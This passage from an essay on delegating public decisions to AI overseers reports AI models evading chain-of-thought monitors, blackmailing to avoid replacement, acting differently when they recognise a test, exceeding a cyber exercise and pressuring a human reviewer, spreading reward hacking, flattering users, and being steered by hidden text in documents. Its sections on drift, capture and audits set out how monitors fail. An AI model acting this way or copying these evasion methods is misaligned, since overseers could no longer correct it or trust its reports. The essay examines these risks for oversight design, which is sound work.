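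The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a true explanation of one decision should help an observer to predict the next. Suppose an observer predicts 80% of a model's decisions correctly without seeing its explanations, and 85% after reading them. The explanations have then delivered a quarter of the possible improvement:

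(0.85 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

The 18 models tested scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations contain real information. The explanations also helped observers, all of them AI models, more than those that other, stronger models had written for the same decisions. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

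Larger models may be better at this, though the studies disagree. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and found that their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models. In Young's tests, the training method and the model's family mattered more than size.

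Officials can't reliably explain their own thinking either. In his 2026 article, Caputo cites 1970s psychological research showing that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. A model's reasons may be no worse than an official's, and they are much easier to test. If the ministry's letter attributes the frozen payments to 30 missing addresses, an examiner can add the addresses and resubmit the file. If the system still freezes the payments, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. Caputo recommends tests of this kind, along with checks that the evidence a model cites is real.

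He no longer wants courts to rely mainly on an AI's explanations, because that encourages the after-the-fact justifications the law was meant to exclude. Courts would ask whether the agency had properly audited the system. If it had, they would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable, unless a challenger found a specific flaw. Given the experiments, this seems a better use of judges' time than reading model-written reasons, though it is less helpful to a head teacher who wants to know what happened to her own school.

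Another approach is to take the decision away from the model. Basu and Chakraborty had models extract the relevant facts from each case, then applied a fixed set of rules to reach the decision. This roughly halved the typical model's rate of unwarranted changes, but GPT-5.2's rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. Anyone can read such rules and see why they produced a result. But like any formula, they cope badly with cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee.

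### Value choices that look like calculations

Even a truthful explanation of one decision can leave out the most important choice, which is how strict to make the system. Suppose 50 of the country's 1,000 schools inflate their pupil counts. On a lenient setting, the audit system catches 30 of them and wrongly freezes payments to 10 honest schools. On a strict setting, it catches 45 and wrongly freezes payments to 60. The ministry can't determine from the data whether catching 15 more cheats is worth harming 50 more honest schools.

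If the ministry then tells an honest school that "the system flagged you", it presents its own choice as a technical finding. Caputo calls this "value laundering". Boris Johnson did something similar when he blamed a "mutant algorithm" for exam grades that largely followed from his own ministers' instructions. Caputo would make agencies record the trade-offs in their systems and how they settled them. Under Tucker's conditions for independent agencies, elected politicians would have to settle the big trade-offs themselves.

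### Who pays when nobody can be fired?

The threat of dismissal gives a central bank governor a reason to take care, but a model has no salary or reputation to lose. Switching off a bad system protects the next applicant, and retraining it can change its behaviour more directly than a threat changes an official's. Caputo sees retraining as a possible advantage of AI, though he notes that models can game their training or merely appear to comply. Neither remedy penalises the person who chose the bad system, so people and organisations have to face the consequences.

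In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a long study of who should answer for what AI agents do. For a public decision, the candidates are the minister, the agency and the supplier.

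The minister can answer for the goal and the settings, and voters can remove the government, though that doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed. But the minister may have left office before the harm becomes public, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings on Robodebt show how far officials' assurances can excuse a minister who is still in office.

The case for holding suppliers liable is that they know the most about their models and have profits to lose. In 2024 an American court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test whether a developer is liable for inadequate safeguards. The EU's new product liability rules apply to software sold from 9 December 2026, including systems that keep learning after the sale. They cover injuries,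 damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused benefit. A supplier can argue, often correctly, that the agency chose the settings. If suppliers had to pay only for wrongly frozen payments, they would have a reason to build systems that let cheats through.

The agency is the easiest party for an injured person to find, and it can correct everyone's case. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people £1,500 each, and 100 of them sue and win. The agency pays £150,000 and keeps the £1.35 million it owes the rest. A repaired system can process all the old files again, so a court could order the agency to find the other 900. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a flawed system has made could leave millions of people unsure of their status, so it may often be better for judges to order repairs and leave the decisions in force.

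Taxpayers pay the agency's bill, as they did for Robodebt. Caputo's dossier would at least name the officials who own the system and can authorise changes to it. An agency could recover money from a supplier that sold it a defective model, if the contract allows.

The injured person may also have to prove that somebody was careless, and with AI perhaps nobody was. Strict liability would make whoever deployed the system pay anyway. Blycha and colleagues treat which rule applies as unsettled, and worry that organisations will avoid AI agents if they can't trace or insure the risk. But they reject the excuse that no one could have predicted a particular mistake, since AI agents are well known to exceed their instructions sometimes. Their paper promotes a registry that would tie every AI agent to a legal person, so they have some interest in making the gap in the law look large.

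### Rost's argument

Replays, audits and lawsuits only help if overseers can recognise a bad decision when they see the evidence. Rost thinks a sufficiently capable AI would make that impossible. His argument has four steps:

1. Oversight of expert bodies works because the overseers can roughly follow them. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether a central bank has met its inflation target, and can judge whether its excuses make sense.
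2. As a result, the checks on such bodies usually fail separately. A central bank may be secretive, but a committee can still question its governor and a government can still replace him.
3. An AI far more capable than people in most areas of government would be beyond its overseers. Rost distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy. A court can't examine a commercial risk score if the company hides the method, but publishing the method would solve that. Some of a superintelligence's reasoning might defeat people who could see all of it.
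4. The checks would then fail together, because they all rely on the same ability to judge the AI's work. A committee would learn little from the AI's records or its testimony, and wouldn't know when to impose a sanction.

Simple arithmetic shows why the last step matters. If three checks each miss 20% of bad decisions and their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they always fail together, 20% get through.

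Rost argues that shutting the AI down, as a last resort, works only if the AI accepts it or can't prevent it. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either for an AI that capable.

The weakest step is probably the first. People can often check a result without being able to follow how somebody reached it, and Caputo argues that checking is generally easier than producing. An inspector who could never have devised a company's tax scheme may still notice that the accounts don't add up. Other AI systems could help with the checking, although they would add little if they all made the same mistakes. Rost assumes a single AI for simplicity, and accepts that several systems watching one another would change parts of his analysis.

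Rost also considers the objection that his conclusion is circular. He takes his tests from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand the reasons for the rules they live under, and applies them to something he has defined as far more capable than any human. He answers that existing institutions such as central banks get mixed results on the same tests. This is a fair defence of the tests, but his superintelligence still fails some of them more or less by definition. The useful part of his argument is the warning that several safeguards may depend on one ability. That warning also applies to an agency with a dozen review stages and nobody who understands the software.

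### Is a good record enough?

The strongest reply to Rost comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose "service conception" of authority Rost discusses. On this view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already had reason to do better than they would by following their own judgement. Suppose residents of a river valley make the right decision about whether to evacuate 60 times out of 100 on their own, but would make it 90 times out of 100 if they obeyed an AI warning system. They have good reason to obey it, even if none of them understands how it works.

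Raz's conception requires that people can check the record for themselves. That is easy with floods, since everyone can see whether the river rose, but harder when the AI's decisions change the outcome. If the system closes a school that it predicts will fail, nobody learns whether the school would have failed. Rost adds that a very capable AI could influence the figures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measured what people cared about.

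A good record is also weak evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster. A system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The record also applies only to the version of the model that produced it, so a replacement has to be judged on its own performance.

Another objection, based on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, would apply even to an AI overseer with a perfect record. As Rost presents the theory, people are unfree if somebody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. A tenant whose landlord could evict her at any moment depends on his goodwill, however kind he has been. Citizens would be in the same position under a benevolent AI that nobody could effectively challenge. Rost concludes that better institutions can't solve this if the problem is the gap in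 ability between people and the AI.

That may be too pessimistic, because control doesn't always require understanding. If the ministry can switch off its audit system on Friday and send its own inspectors to the schools on Monday, it has real power over the system, even if it can't follow the system's reasoning. A ministry that has dismissed its inspectors has much less power over it, and that could happen with today's software.

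## How could an AI overseer drift or be captured?

A ministry that has kept its inspectors can switch off its AI audit system, but first it has to notice that something is wrong. The system may grow more lenient, or start to favour somebody, while its letters to schools look the same. Like a formula, an AI system can drift because the world changes, exceptions accumulate or people game the numbers. Its supplier can also replace the model that makes the decisions.

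Much of the evidence comes from AI systems doing ordinary tasks such as programming or answering questions. Fewer studies examine them judging someone else's work, so applying the results to an overseer takes some care.

### New model, old threshold

Suppose the audit system gives each school a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the ministry freezes payments to any school above 80. In March, 50 of 1,000 schools score above 80 and another 30 score from 78 to 80. In April the supplier installs a new model that scores every school three points higher. The ministry now freezes payments to 80 schools, although neither the threshold nor the schools' behaviour has changed.

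*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reports a shift of this sort. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of 100 sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5% of the same set in June.

Suppliers don't always foresee such changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

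These were chatbots, but an auditor that became as agreeable as GPT-4o would accept more excuses from schools. The schools would have no reason to complain, whereas OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who could point out its mistake.

### Writing for the judge

People who need an AI system's approval will try to learn what it rewards. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, reports a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations in which language models chose the shortlists. Applicants whose CVs were written by the model choosing the shortlist were 23 to 60% more likely to make it than equally qualified people who wrote their own. An applicant who finds out which model an employer uses can therefore gain an advantage without lying. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half.

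In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues gamed a popular test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. Their program returned the same text to every question and achieved a win rate of 86.5%. They had designed the text to confuse the judge, so this is a worst case, but it shows that an AI judge can give a high score to a program that doesn't try to answer the questions.

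An AI system under review can also learn to evade the reviewer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one model read another's written reasoning during programming tasks, and the monitor caught a lot of cheating. They then trained the monitored model to avoid being caught as well as to score highly. Under strong training pressure, it kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. This direct test of oversight suggests that a monitor can become less useful once developers use its verdicts to train the model it monitors.

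### Does the model know it is a test?

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The developer was acting as a human reviewer, so the model was trying to corrupt a check from outside.

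Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models more often recognising that they are being tested.

The system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. The company's investigators examined the model's internal computations during automated safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

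An older experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. This comparison groups the runs by the model's own conclusion, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

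None of these models was acting as an overseer. But a ministry that tests an audit system on invented schools has the same problem, because the system may perform well only when the schools look invented.

### Judges that share a blind spot

Using one AI system to check another helps only if the checker catches what the other misses. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 tended to score its own news summaries above those by other models or by people. Other models favoured their own writing more strongly after being trained to recognise it.

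A model may favour its own answers because it is biased or because those answers are better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with known correct answers. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers, but when those answers were wrong, the models were especially likely to prefer them anyway. Letting the judge reason at length before giving a verdict made this error less common.

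Using an AI judge from a different company removes only some of the risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

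Suppose each of three AI auditors misses 20% of the schools that cheat. Half of those misses involve a trick that none of the three can recognise, and the rest are independent. Adding the second auditor reduces the share of cheating schools that escape detection from 20% to about 11%. Adding the third reduces it only to about 10%, and more auditors with the same blind spot could not bring it below 10%.

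### What happens after one cheat succeeds

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

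These results come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
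| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The automatic check was a kind of overseer, and its mistaken approvals caused most of the damage. The AI reviewer did much better, approving only one of 172 cheats. It was the same model as the workers, which counts against the idea that a model will always be lenient when reviewing work by the same model. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat copied it anyway. Vaid suggests that the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test, which every correct solution failed.

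In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The spread of cheating depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the same networks moved on to a second problem. It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

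The agents that copied one another were workers, not reviewers. Vaid didn't test whether an AI reviewer becomes lenient after seeing other reviewers approve bad work, which would be more useful for a ministry to know.

### Whoever writes the instructions

A deployed model normally reads written instructions before each case, and the supplier can change them in minutes. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the instructions for its chatbot Grok. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI called the change unauthorised, admitted that someone had bypassed its review process, and started publishing Grok's instructions.

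People noticed within hours because the replies were bizarre and public. But if somebody added a line telling the school audit system to treat gaps in one chain's records as clerical errors, the chain's schools would keep their money and every other school would be treated as before. Outsiders would notice only if they compared the chain's results with those of similar schools.

A government that runs an AI audit system could add a line to its instructions directly. The minister who allegedly pressed Britain's National Rivers Authority for leniency had to ask a person, who could refuse and resign. An audit system can't resign, and an official who wants to change its instructions may need to persuade only one technician.

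Governments already influence what AI models output. China's published rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The agency was judging a rival country's products, but its finding is consistent with China's rules.

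A supplier or government could also train the model to have a preference that no one can find by reading its instructions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Most public bodies that buy a commercial model can also only converse with it.

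### Text meant for the reviewer

The party under review can influence an AI reviewer more simply, by hiding instructions in the material the reviewer has to read. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found such instructions in 17 research papers whose authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white text or tiny fonts, told any AI reviewer to be positive. One author defended them as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI when the rules forbade it, but that defence is less convincing because the instructions asked for praise.

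*Nikkei* discovered that people had tried this, but not whether it worked. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), by Rui Ye and colleagues, had already tested it and found that hidden text raised an AI reviewer's average score for papers from about 5.3 to 8 out of 10. Developers have since made models harder to mislead in this way, but people keep finding new wordings that work.

A bidder may be able to influence an AI overseer with hidden text, such as white text on a white page. Bidders can flatter or bribe human officials, but can rarely influence them this way. The risk is smallest where the system takes its facts from somebody other than the applicant, as in Albania's plan to collect bidders' documents from public registries. It is larger where doctors, schools or companies write long explanations in their own words.

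### An outside look at Anthropic

Outsiders can seldom check how well an AI company oversees its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The report included Claude's review of that argument, so a model helped assess the risk from its own family of models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave an outside opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, but had no other access to Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

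Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will no longer hold once the models are capable enough.

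METR got much more access for a second review in November, which covered the risk of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public learned less about METR's reasons this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers.

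Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR also has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that scientists can spot an evaluator who is too friendly to a company. This is a good answer to the worry about social ties, but it depends on what the company lets the evaluator publish.

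### If institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a broader risk, which doesn't require anyone to tamper with a model. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Rich countries raise roughly half their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, so a government that impoverishes its workers loses revenue. It also needs soldiers to obey orders and clerks to process forms. If AI systems do most of this work, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens.

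The loss would be gradual, because each replacement makes sense on its own. A ministry saves money by sacking its inspectors and looks wasteful if it keeps them. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect the losses to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could further weaken the voters who might have objected.

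Governments already spend heavily on people who produce little, such as pensioners, who vote and whose children vote too. But pensioners gained their pensions in societies that depended on workers, who expected to grow old themselves, so their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anybody's work was needed.

States that live on oil revenue are probably the closest real comparison, since they depend less on taxpayers. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that growing oil income made them less democratic. Norway was a solid democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state needs its citizens' taxes less, although the Norwegian state still needs its citizens' labor to function.

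Critics also point out that people would have AI systems working for them. A citizen with a capable AI adviser might understand a budget, or fight an unlawful debt far better than Robodebt's victims could. People would also still own companies and vote. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that these powers may not last if the institutions that protect them no longer depend on people, though neither side can test its forecast yet.

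The argument applies to oversight most strongly where staff can refuse to carry out an order. But their ability to refuse was never a very strong protection. Front-line staff raised concerns about Robodebt, and the scheme continued for years.

### The inspector who takes no bribes

Human inspectors get tired, make friends with the people they inspect and sometimes take bribes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that instead assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit.

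An AI auditor has no use for a bribe, which is an advantage over the Gujarat auditors. But the Gujarat experiment changed who paid the auditors without making them any less greedy, and somebody also has to pay an AI auditor's supplier. If the factory being audited chooses the supplier, the supplier has much the same reason to please the factory as a credit rating agency had to please a bank.

Identical copies also change how corruption is distributed. Suppose a country has 100 districts, each with its own inspector, and each inspector has a 2% chance of being corrupt. On average, two districts get a corrupt inspector, and comparison with the honest ones may expose them. If one AI system inspects every district and has a 2% chance of being tampered with, the average is still two districts, but it comes from a 2% chance that all 100 are affected and a 98% chance that none are. However, investigators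 can examine a copy of the AI system as often as they like, while a human inspector would not tolerate unlimited examination.

The clearest advantage of an AI overseer is that it can review far more records than people can. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for cases where the models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At five minutes per record, more than 400 people would have needed a year to do the same review. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

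An earlier AI search of about 141,000 records had found only three of the four. It had missed a whole set of records, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing material to share with METR.

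## What conditions should a delegation to an AI system carry?

A legislature that lets an AI system make public decisions can require outside checks from the start, along with other conditions that earlier delegations needed but often lacked.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year for a housing allowance and wants an AI system to approve or refuse them. A caseworker can decide about 1,000 claims a year, so the agency employs 100. Parliament might allow the system on these terms:

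1. Parliament sets the eligibility rules and states how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval.
2. The system may approve a claim, or refuse it on one of four listed grounds, such as income above the limit. Caseworkers decide everything else.
3. One named official answers for the system, can stop it at any time and bears the consequences if it fails.
4. The agency runs a fixed version and gives notice before any change that would alter who gets paid.
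5. Every refusal letter states the ground and the evidence, and the claimant can ask a caseworker to decide the claim afresh.
6. The agency publishes every override of the system, with the reason and the office that ordered it.
7. The permission ends after four years unless parliament renews it.
8. The agency keeps enough trained caseworkers to take the work back.

### What the terms cost

New Zealand's published inflation target is the precedent for having elected people set the goal. For a benefits agency, the hard part is deciding claims when the file leaves some doubt. If parliament decides that a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong approval, the system should refuse a claim only when the chance that the claimant qualifies is below one in six, because at one in six the expected harm of refusing (5 × 1/6) equals that of approving (1 × 5/6). Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating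 by Robot*, point out that algorithms often make officials put numbers on value judgements they used to make without them, and warn against leaving such choices to junior analysts. But most members of parliament would prefer not to vote for a ratio, because they would be knowingly agreeing to pay some people who don't qualify.

Michigan's experience is the reason to keep fraud off the list of decisions delegated to an AI system. The state's automated system accused nearly 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) puts the error rate at 85%. A short list leaves more work for staff. If a fifth of claims fall outside it, the agency still needs 20 caseworkers.

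*AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for ranking requests for humanitarian aid, has a stricter rule. Its system can queue cases for people to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". This may be less safe than it sounds, because caseworkers with a long queue may refuse whatever the system marks as doubtful. Letting the system refuse on a few narrow grounds that anyone can check against a payslip seems better.

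One named official should be responsible for the system, as a case in Idaho shows. The state's health agency built a tool that cut disabled people's hours of home care. When lawyers questioned the staff who had worked on it, each blamed someone else until, in the words of one lawyer quoted by Calo and Citron, "everybody was pointing around in a circle". The official also needs power over the system. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), by CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, defines oversight as the ability to monitor, modify, suspend or end a system's use, and an official without that ability can only take the blame. Most of the people responsible for Robodebt had left their jobs before any penalty came, so the agency might hold back part of the official's pay for some years. But good candidates may then refuse the job, and whoever accepts it may be too cautious to switch on a system that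 would help most claimants.

A case in Arkansas supports the right to reasons and an appeal. Until 2016, nurses there interviewed disabled people and decided how much home care they needed. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm, which recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. Weekly hours of care fell by an average of 43% for the people in one lawsuit. In court, the algorithm's author worked through a plaintiff's case by hand and found a mistake that nobody at the agency had noticed. A federal judge barred the agency from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

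Claimants also need the evidence behind the letter. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists three disputes in which challengers got full access to it, in Arkansas, Idaho and the Dutch childcare case, and all three ended in some remedy. A challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed without access to the evidence. This doesn't prove that access wins cases, because challengers with strong cases may be more likely to get it. If the housing system refuses 20,000 claims and a tenth of those people appeal, the 2,000 appeals would occupy four caseworkers, assuming each appeal takes twice the usual time.

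A delegation should fix the model version because an update can change how the model behaves, as when OpenAI's update made ChatGPT flattering. Caputo suggests that agencies define in advance how large a shift in outcomes triggers notice, and compare versions on a constant set of test cases. The housing agency could run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 past claims and count the decisions that changed, as well as comparing refusal rates. If 300 approvals became refusals and 300 refusals became approvals, the refusal rate would stay the same even though 600 people got a different answer. The drawback of fixing the version is that the agency will often be running an older model than it could buy, and must pay the supplier to keep that model available.

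Publishing overrides would expose the kind of private pressure that a minister allegedly put on Britain's water pollution regulator. It could also discourage caseworkers from correcting mistakes. A civil-society participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggested that staff using Avola, a system that advises on benefit claims, might have to justify any disagreement in writing, with quality inspectors watching. If so, agreeing with the system would be easier than correcting it. Caputo would have agencies look for reviewers who never disagree or who approve faster than anyone could read, and would require written reasons for the highest-stakes decisions, whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

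The best argument for giving a delegation an end date is the Barnett formula, which was introduced as a stopgap in 1978 and is still used to set budgets. But an end date also means that a minister who finds the system's approvals expensive can end it by not acting each time it comes up for renewal, much as Congress has let the base-closure process lapse.

The pandemic shows why the agency should keep its caseworkers. Ho and colleagues report that one American state estimated it needed at least three times as many staff to handle unemployment claims, but its workforce grew by only 42% in a year. Under these terms the housing agency would need about 35 caseworkers: 20 for claims outside the list, four for appeals, six for audits and five for a continuing trial against human decisions. It would save 65 salaries instead of 100, before paying for the software. But if it switched the system off,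 those 35 people could decide only about 2,900 of the 8,300 claims that arrive each month. The backlog would grow by more than 5,000 a month unless the agency paid some claims first and checked them later.

### How many decisions should auditors check?

With 20,000 claims outside the list and 5,000 in the trial, the system would decide 75,000 a year. If 1% of its decisions are wrong, a randomly chosen one has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that n of them are all right is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that has to fall below 5%:

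n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

So the auditors must check 299 decisions. If only 0.1% are wrong, they must check 2,995. Three divided by the error rate gives the approximate number of checks needed.

Finding no errors in a sample of 299 decisions is only limited evidence that a system is accurate. If 1% of its decisions were wrong, 750 people a year would get the wrong decision, and one audit of this size in twenty would still find no errors.

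A random audit can easily miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1,500 of the 75,000 claimants need an interpreter, and the system gets 5% of their claims wrong and no others. The overall error rate is then 0.1%. A random sample of 299 files would include about six of these claimants and have only a 26% chance of containing an error. If the auditors sample the group separately, 59 files are enough. To find a 1% error rate within the group, they would need up to 299 of its files. With 20 such groups the total approaches 6,000, which is why the audits need six caseworkers. Separate sampling also requires someone to identify the right groups.

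The arithmetic assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. An AI auditor that runs on the same model as the system may misread the same documents in the same way. If it catches only one error in five, a 1% error rate looks like 0.2%, and it must check 1,497 files instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one. If it makes all the same mistakes as the system, it will find none of them however many files it checks. Another company's model may also make some of the same mistakes, so people should use the original documents to decide at least the sampled claims themselves, before they see the system's answers.

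### Is existing law enough?

Coglianese and Lehr think American law already allows a good deal of machine decision-making. The required intelligible principle is easy to supply, because a machine-learning system can't run until someone specifies mathematically what it should maximise. Judges distrust delegation to private companies because companies have their own interests, a concern that they think doesn't apply to algorithms. Officials can also reject an algorithm's results or switch it off. They argue that relying on an algorithm is legally much like relying on a thermometer to decide how to store fish.

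The comparison suits the statistical models of 2017 better than a system that reads claim files and follows written instructions. A supplier with its own commercial interests trained that system for many purposes before the agency bought it, so the agency's stated goal may not be the only thing shaping the system's answers.

Courts also ask whether a procedure treats individuals fairly, weighing the claimant's stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government of a better procedure. A system with a low measured error rate could do well on this test, but judges have never settled what rate is acceptable. In 1976 the Supreme Court accepted a procedure for disability benefits in which appeals overturned 3.3% of decisions. In other cases, judges have called an error rate of 19% slight and one of 12% high. Coglianese and Lehr add that reversals understate the error rate, because some people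 with good claims never appeal.

They concede that welfare benefits may be an exception. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to appear in person before the official who decides whether to stop their payments, which may rule out leaving that decision to a machine. They also expected courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of the statutes they administer, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024.

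Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argued that responsible automation might serve the law's values better than the present system does, though he worried that automation could lack empathy. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, rightly stress how often human officials get things wrong. In 2023, American states handled nearly half of their refusals of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice, according to Ho and colleagues. A faulty notice doesn't mean the refusal itself was wrong, but human officials still set a low standard for an automated system to beat.

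Calo and Citron reply that Coglianese and Lehr confuse a legal test with the reasons for having it. Legislatures give agencies power because agency staff know the subject, can respond to individual cases and can adapt when circumstances change. Officials who can't explain their own software have given up those advantages. If an agency merely runs a supplier's product, the legislature could hire the supplier directly.

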